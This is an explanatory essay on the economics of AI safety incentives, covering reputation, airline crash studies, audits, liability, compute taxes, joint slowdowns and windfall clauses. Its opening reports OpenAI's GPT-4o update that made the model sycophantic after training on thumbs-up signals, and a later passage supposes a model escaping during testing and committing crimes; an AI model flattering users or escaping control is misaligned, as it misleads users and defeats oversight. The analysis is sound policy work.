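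OpenAI trains its models to give answers that score highly on several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific launch test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' response over the experts' doubts.

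OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over such behaviour even when user tests look good.

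This resembles the teachers' problem. OpenAI gave more weight to something it could easily measure, and the model got worse in a way that no launch test measured. User approval can therefore be a poor guide to safety, even when it comes from people using the real product.

The update lasted only a few days and OpenAI published no sales figures, so the episode doesn't show that flattery wins market share. OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, partly because anyone could notice the flattery by reading the answers. A fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks could go uncorrected for much longer.

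### Do passengers avoid unsafe airlines?

A plane crash is about as visible as a safety failure can be. If buyers punish poor safety anywhere, they should do so here.

Insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs after a crash, but an airline can't insure against losing passengers. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared demand after crashes with the demand they would have expected without them. They found little or no loss before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of a loss after that. Share prices fell after crashes, but shareholders' losses were small compared with the cost to society.

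Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* reports an estimate that the lost demand equals 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, or about 1% of a year's. It also describes a study of Taiwanese airlines from 1981 to 1999 that found a larger loss, on average about 22% of an airline's monthly traffic for two and a half months, or nearly 5% of a year's.

In the running example, each AI firm earns $5 billion a year before safety spending. A loss of 1% would cost it about $50 million, and a loss as large as the Taiwanese figure would cost it about $230 million. A $50 million precaution that lowered the chance of an accident by ten percentage points would save the firm only $5 million to $23 million in lost business on average, so fear of losing customers wouldn't justify it.

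Passengers also forgive aircraft models after crashes. *After the Crash* (Barnett and Lofaso, 1983) found no detectable resistance to flying the DC-10 less than a year after one crashed in Chicago in 1979.

Air travel also held up after a series of plane crashes in the United States in early 2025. Insurance Journal's *Near Misses, Fatal Crashes Force Airlines to Confront Worried Fliers* (2025) reports that officials expected 4.9% more airport passengers in the first three weeks of March than a year earlier. The figure covers the whole industry, so it can't show whether passengers switched between airlines.

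Passengers may be reasonable to respond only weakly to a crash. Crashes are so rare, and so often involve bad luck, that one crash is weak evidence of whether an airline is careless. Savage argues that passengers can't rank the mainstream airlines by safety, and that an airline that spent more on safety than its rivals couldn't charge more for it. Airlines rarely advertise their safety records, partly because doing so would remind people that planes crash.

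Safety differences are easier to notice when they are large. Between 2000 and 2007, the risk of dying on a flight was about 1 in 14 million on airlines from traditionally rich countries and about 1 in 800,000 on airlines from the least safe group of countries. Savage thinks passengers can recognise a "notorious" airline and avoid it. How an airline becomes notorious is unclear, and Savage suggests researching this.

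Flying is very safe even though passengers respond little to crashes. Government safety standards are one likely reason, so airlines' safety record is weak evidence that customers alone can keep companies careful.

Car buyers have more information, because governments crash-test new cars and publish the results as star ratings. A buyer can compare the safety of two models without waiting for accidents. Savage points out that some buyers still choose cars with fewer safety features to save money.

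A car safety rating that covers only the car's occupants leaves out the danger to other people. A heavy car protects the people inside it in a collision but makes the collision more dangerous for people in a lighter car. Similarly, an AI safety rating that measured only harm to customers would leave out harm to everyone else.

### Can reputation protect quality that buyers can't see?

Sellers can have reason to maintain quality that buyers can't see in advance if buyers can detect poor quality later and stop buying. Klein and Leffler (1981) show in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that a seller will keep its promises if the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than the immediate gain.

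The seller must therefore earn more than its costs. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of a high-quality product, the seller has no future profit to protect and does better by cheating. A price war between AI companies could weaken the incentive not to cheat, even if it didn't change what customers want.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that preceded a well-known 1983 article, derives the extra profit a seller needs. Let g be what the seller saves on each sale by cutting quality, i the interest rate for one period, and n the number of periods before buyers notice. A seller that cheats saves g in each of those n periods and then loses the premium forever. Honesty pays if the premium is at least

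$$g\,[(1+i)^n - 1]$$

Suppose an AI service costs $100 per customer per month to provide carefully and $80 to provide carelessly, so g is $20. With interest at 10% a year, the developer needs this premium:

| Time before buyers notice | Premium per month |
|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.16 |
| 1 year | $2 |
| 5 years | $12 |
| 10 years | $32 |

Reputation therefore easily enforces quality that buyers discover quickly. A chatbot that invents facts every day will soon lose its good reputation among people who check its answers. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) finds that better firms end up with more customers even when buyers judge quality imperfectly after using the product, because fewer customers leave and word of mouth brings in others.

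Expert buyers can speed this up. A bank's security team might test a model for weeks before the bank signs a contract, and if the developer sells the same model to everyone, customers with less expertise benefit too. But the bank will mostly test for faults that could hurt it.

Rare harms are much harder to deter this way. Shapiro cites safety features as something buyers may struggle to judge even after a purchase. If buyers have only a 1% chance each month of discovering that the developer has cut corners, the premium in the example rises to $16. If the chance is 0.1%, it rises to about $160, more than the whole cost of the service. Few customers would pay that much for a promise they couldn't check, though an outside audit could make a lapse easier to discover.

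The incentive also weakens if a firm doesn't expect to be in business for long, or has little profit to lose. Savage describes research on 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. A fall in operating margin from average to one standard deviation below average was associated with a 7.5% higher accident rate. The link held only for small and medium-sized airlines, and low profits may not have caused the accidents.

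An AI developer might also discount the future because it expects a race to AGI to end the present market within a few years. If it discounts profits at 50% a year instead of 10%, the premium for a lapse with a 1% monthly chance of discovery rises from $16 to $69.

Klein and Leffler assume that after a seller cheats, its buyers switch to honest sellers. In Taiwan, however, an airline crash also temporarily reduced demand for other airlines by about 5%, so some passengers avoided flying altogether. An AI catastrophe could reduce demand for other firms' AI far more. If it led to the political shutdown that AI companies already fear, even a careful firm's reputation would be worth nothing.

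## How could more precautions be made to pay?

In the running example, a precaution that only slows the model costs a firm $125 million, of which $50 million is outlay and $75 million is lost business. The table shows how five measures could lower that cost, using invented amounts:

| Measure | What it changes | Example | Cost of the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Capability drag, d | Drag falls from 3% to 1.5% | $87.5 million |
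| Audits | Perceived-quality effect, q | A certificate makes the product 2% more attractive | $75 million |
| Liability and insurance | The firm's loss in a disaster, L | The firm would owe $40 billion for a disaster that the precaution makes 0.1 percentage points less likely | $85 million |
| Joint delay | Business lost to rivals | Both firms delay | $50 million |
| Windfall clause | The prize, V | Every firm pledges half the prize to good causes | $87.5 million |

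Research, joint delay and a windfall clause can't bring the cost of the precaution below the $50 million outlay. The precaution can be profitable only if it appeals to buyers or saves the firm money. With a certificate alone, the firm would break even only if the certificate made the product 5% more attractive.

### Research that lowers capability drag

Better training methods already avoid much of the capability loss from safety training, and firms have good reason to adopt them. The main worry is that firms will use them to build more capable models instead of safer ones.

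*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova et al., 2022) is a tool for exploring this problem. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built it with Trager, starts from an imagined puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet the systems on sale several years later are as risky as before.

In the model, each level of safety has a maximum performance that a firm can reach. A breakthrough lets a firm make AI safer at any given level of performance. But the firm can instead keep its old level of risk and gain performance, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

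Suppose firms accept a 5% chance of an accident at a performance level of 100. A breakthrough lowers the risk at that level to 2%, but the risk reaches 5% again at a level of 110. If every firm moves to 110, the risk is the same as before the breakthrough.

The result changes if firms can't easily raise performance. If the performance limit in the example is 103, the risk rises only to about 3%, and any later breakthrough makes AI safer. Firms that care little about safety are the most likely to be at this limit already, so safety research may help most when firms are careless. Safety research could also raise the limit, and firms would then trade some of the added safety for more performance.

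More productive safety research still lowers the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model of three racing developers. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the firms don't change speed, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. But the firms respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the risk ends up at 66%. Faster racing also cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction when the improvements are larger.

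### When dearer computing power makes AI safer

A government could also tax or subsidise computing power, which firms need for both safety and capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model firms that divide their computing power between the two. If a firm spends X_z on performance, z, and X_s on safety, then

$$z = b\,X_z^{\,\beta}, \qquad s = a\,X_s^{\,\alpha}\,z^{-\theta}$$

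Here s is the odds that the firm avoids causing a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power, while a and b are constants. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, as in the share formula with r = 1.

The number θ measures the safety tax. When θ is 1, a 1% rise in performance lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by about 1%, unless the firm spends more on safety. When θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier. Jensen and colleagues suggest this may happen where only safe systems sell, as with self-driving cars.

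They find that when the firms are identical, dearer computing power makes disaster less likely only if

$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

For example, suppose a firm doubles the computing power it uses for both purposes. This multiplies s by 2 to the power α − θβ. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. With θ at 1.5, doubling multiplies s by 0.84, so a 90% chance of avoiding disaster falls to 88%. The danger from better performance outweighs the added safety, so more expensive computing power would reduce the risk. With θ at 0.5, s rises by 19% and the 90% chance rises to 91%, so more expensive computing power would increase the risk.

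Real firms would also change how they divide their computing power when the price changed. Jensen and colleagues allowed for this by solving the model numerically for many settings, so they tested the rule rather than proving it.

The practical difficulty is that a government would need to know θ for the disasters it wants to prevent. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly as they grow, but this is weak evidence about models that might escape human control. A tax on computing power could therefore make AI either safer or more dangerous.

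A government could instead give one firm very cheap computing power. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can't compete, so the firm can be extremely safe and still win. But a smaller subsidy can backfire, even when it goes to the more careful firm, because rivals cut safety to keep up. The large subsidy would also create a near-monopoly, and the result rests on the assumption that the winner gains nothing from making its AI more powerful than winning requires.

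### Audits and certificates

Audits could let a firm earn money from safety work that customers can't see. In the earlier reputation example, a developer needed a premium of about $160 per customer per month to stay honest if buyers had a 0.1% chance each month of catching it cutting corners. An auditor that raised that chance to 5% would lower the premium needed to about $3, which many customers might pay.

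Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire such auditors. In September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), they agreed in December to form internal safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. They also promised to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

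Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Gan adds that the accord doesn't require the companies to publish the results. Customers can't reward a firm for a good audit if they never learn about it, so the accord may barely raise the perceived-quality effect, q. A company could still show its results to large customers, and would have reason to if they were good.

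Auditors also need a reason to be thorough. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study a system in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire private regulators to check whether the companies meet them. Good regulators pay more for staff and tools. Companies can see how good their regulator is before they decide whether to act safely.

Paying regulators only for the violations they catch works badly. If a regulator deters every violation, it catches nobody and earns nothing. It then has no reason to keep paying for good staff, and companies can go back to violating the rules. The researchers recommend always paying regulators except when they miss a violation they should have caught.

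That works only if the government can discover what the regulators missed, so it would still need its own experts. Strict regulators may also slow companies down when the risks are small. The researchers therefore recommend generous payments only where accidents would do a lot of harm to outsiders.

Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors and face no penalty for choosing lenient ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence that developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

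Customers may also ignore an audit of precautions that mainly protect other people. Liability is better suited to those.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, including harm to people who never bought its product. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that liability matters most for harm to these people. If an AI model gives customers bad advice, the developer already has a commercial reason to fix it. But if a model escapes during testing and commits crimes on other people's computers, the victims can't punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere.

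Liability can also strengthen the perceived-quality effect. If a bank has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes, it has more reason to buy a safe model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that the provider can then charge more for access.

However, victims can't sue successfully if they can't trace the harm to a developer, and a developer can't pay more than it is worth. If a disaster would destroy the developer anyway, as in the earlier example, liability for the damage gives it no further reason to take precautions.

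Compulsory insurance could make more precautions pay, because the firm is charged for the risk before any disaster happens. Suppose the law required the firm to insure against $200 billion of damage to others. A precaution that lowered the annual chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points would cut a fair premium by $200 million a year, more than the precaution's $125 million cost. Trout cites studies of environmental damage which find that firms unable to pay for accidents take less care, and that compulsory insurance can help.

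Insurance also gives a firm less reason to be careful, since the insurer pays for its accidents. An insurer can respond by inspecting the firm, charging it more for bad practices, or making it pay part of any claim. This doesn't always work, and insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. But American car insurers jointly funded an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

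Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the outcome, but his proposal is fairly narrow. It would require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialist insurer that they might own together. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer, because it would still bear the risk itself.

Such insurance would be hard to price because there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. If the insurer in the example thought the precaution lowered the risk by only 0.05 points, the premium would fall by $100 million and the firm wouldn't buy the precaution.

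### Agreements to slow down together

If every firm delays by the same amount, their market shares don't change. *Multi-activity contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2010) explains when rivals gain from agreeing to restrict something they all do, and why they may still break the agreement.

In their model, two rivals compete for a prize through several activities, such as improving their products and lobbying. A rival's strength is its efforts in all the activities multiplied together, with each effort first raised to a power that measures how much that activity matters.

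Suppose two equal AI firms compete for a $10 billion prize by improving their products, with a power of 0.6, and by racing to release them sooner, with a power of 0.4. In equilibrium, each firm spends a quarter of the prize times an activity's power on that activity, which is $1.5 billion on improvement and $1 billion on racing. Each has an even chance of winning, so it expects a profit of $2.5 billion. If both stop racing, their chances of winning and their spending on improvement stay the same, so each expects a profit of $3.5 billion.

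A firm that is much better at racing than its rival would lose from the agreement. If the firms are otherwise equal, one prefers to keep racing if its racing costs are less than about 40% of its rival's. A developer with unusually cheap computing power might therefore oppose a joint slowdown, even if it would gain from one with an equally matched rival.

Even equal firms would be tempted to break an agreement to limit spending on racing. Suppose they agree to spend no more than $200 million each. If one keeps to the limit, the other's next dollar of racing brings in about $5. In this example, a firm gains by breaking any limit below the $1 billion it would otherwise spend, and the tighter the limit, the more that next dollar brings in.

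A fine could remove the temptation to drop out of a joint delay secretly. In the running example, a firm that does this gains $125 million, because it saves the $50 million it would have spent and takes $75 million of business from its rival. If the authorities catch half of all cheats, the fine has to exceed $250 million to deter cheating.

Even without a fine, firms might keep an agreement if they expect their rivals to retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can keep pace with safety research and threaten to race forever if either speeds up. The threat works only if racing is dangerous enough and each firm discovers the other's progress soon enough.

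For example, suppose a year of racing raises a firm's profit by 10%, a year of racing by its rival lowers that profit by 4%, and safety research advances at half the speed of a full race. Firms discount future profits at 10% a year. If racing carries a 3.1% annual risk of disaster, the agreement holds only if new models stay hidden for less than about nine months. At a 4% risk, it holds even if they stay hidden for up to nine years. If all these rates were ten times as high, both limits would be a tenth as long.

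### The 2026 pacing proposals

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to back international work on the tools needed to slow development.

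Amodei's November essay proposed legislation to put this into practice. It would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, and would let the government block risky training. A law like this could provide the penalty that a voluntary agreement lacks.

Critics worry that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies' profits. This is hard to rule out because, in the contest model, each firm gains $1 billion when both stop racing, whether racing was dangerous or simply brought customers better products sooner. The companies' support for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that the public would gain from it.

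*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a related complaint from chatbot subscribers, who sued the companies over their leaders' public support for slowing down. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

American law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which courts weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting instead of banning them outright. Gan also thinks the law could treat safety standards and limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. That distinction is harder to maintain when a delay keeps a better product off the market. A law that imposed the same delay on every company would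 at least remove the need for an agreement between them.

Firms outside the agreement are a separate problem. If firms with 80% of the market adopt the precaution that slows the model, an outsider with the other 20% gains about $48 million of business without doing anything, so each firm would like the others to join while it stays out. American law could bind every American developer but not Chinese ones, and that gap matters most for a long slowdown.

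Another way to remove the advantage of racing, described by Gan, is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and in Gan's model the firms slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, developers would probably publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could read what they published. The model also covers only the risk of losing control of AI, not the risk of misuse, which open publication might increase.

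### Commitments that depend on rivals

Some companies have made their safety commitments less binding if rivals don't match them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets its safeguards against severe harm. The new version lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics cited the decision in a statement against the company, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic still delayed a training run on its own that November, so dropping the commitments didn't mean it would never slow down before other firms did.

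A firm risks less money by making a conditional commitment. In the running example, a firm that promises to delay only if its rival does too never loses more than $50 million, whereas promising to delay regardless would lose it $125 million if the rival carried on. The firm might therefore accept a much longer delay on this condition than it would ever promise unconditionally.

The wording of the condition matters. If each firm waits for the other to slow down first, neither does. If each may weaken its safeguards once any rival has done so, the least careful firm can set the standard for everyone, much as in Polborn's model. A promise to start slowing down and continue as long as rivals do the same is closer to the agreement in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It can work if each firm can check what the others are doing.

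### Sharing the prize

If all firms sign a windfall clause, a pledge to donate part of any enormous profits, they compete only for what the winner keeps. Suppose two equal firms race for a $100 billion prize with r at 1. A precaution that slows one firm by 3% costs that firm $800 million, including the money spent on it. If both firms have pledged half the prize, the cost falls to $425 million.

The earlier example of a windfall clause assumed that firms value a donation at 80% of what keeping the money would be worth to them. The benefit depends heavily on this assumption. The next table applies Bova and colleagues' formulas to two teams that know each other's capabilities, with μ at 2 and enmity at 1. Each firm's expected payoff includes the value it places on donations:

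| Pledge | Value of a donated dollar to the firm | Disaster risk | Expected payoff, as a fraction of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 42% | 0.29 |
| Half the prize | 80 cents | 25% | 0.49 |
| Half the prize | 20 cents | 36% | 0.22 |
| Half the prize | Nothing | 42% | 0.15 |

A firm that values donations highly gains from the clause even before counting the public's benefit, because it values the donations its rival makes after winning. A firm that cares only about its own profit loses half its expected payoff and behaves no more safely. In this model, a firm loses only the prize it might have won if there is a disaster, so halving the prize halves both what the firm could gain and what it could lose. If a disaster would also destroy the firm's existing business, even a selfish firm would take fewer risks for a smaller prize.

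Each firm might hope that only the others sign. To address this, the researchers propose a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has joined, though a single refusal would block it. They also find that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, and that firms rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. Firms may also expect signing early to cost them little, because most will probably never make such large profits.

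It may be hard to make the winner pay. A company that had just built the most powerful technology in the world might be able to obstruct any court that tried to enforce its pledge.

A windfall clause mainly encourages precautions that delay a model, because it reduces what a firm loses by finishing later. If it also covered ordinary profits, it would weaken the incentive to buy precautions that customers like. In the $10 billion market, halving the profits at stake would cut what a firm gains from a popular precaution from $100 million to $50 million, just enough to cover its cost. The clause should therefore apply only to profits far larger than AI companies earn from selling their products today.
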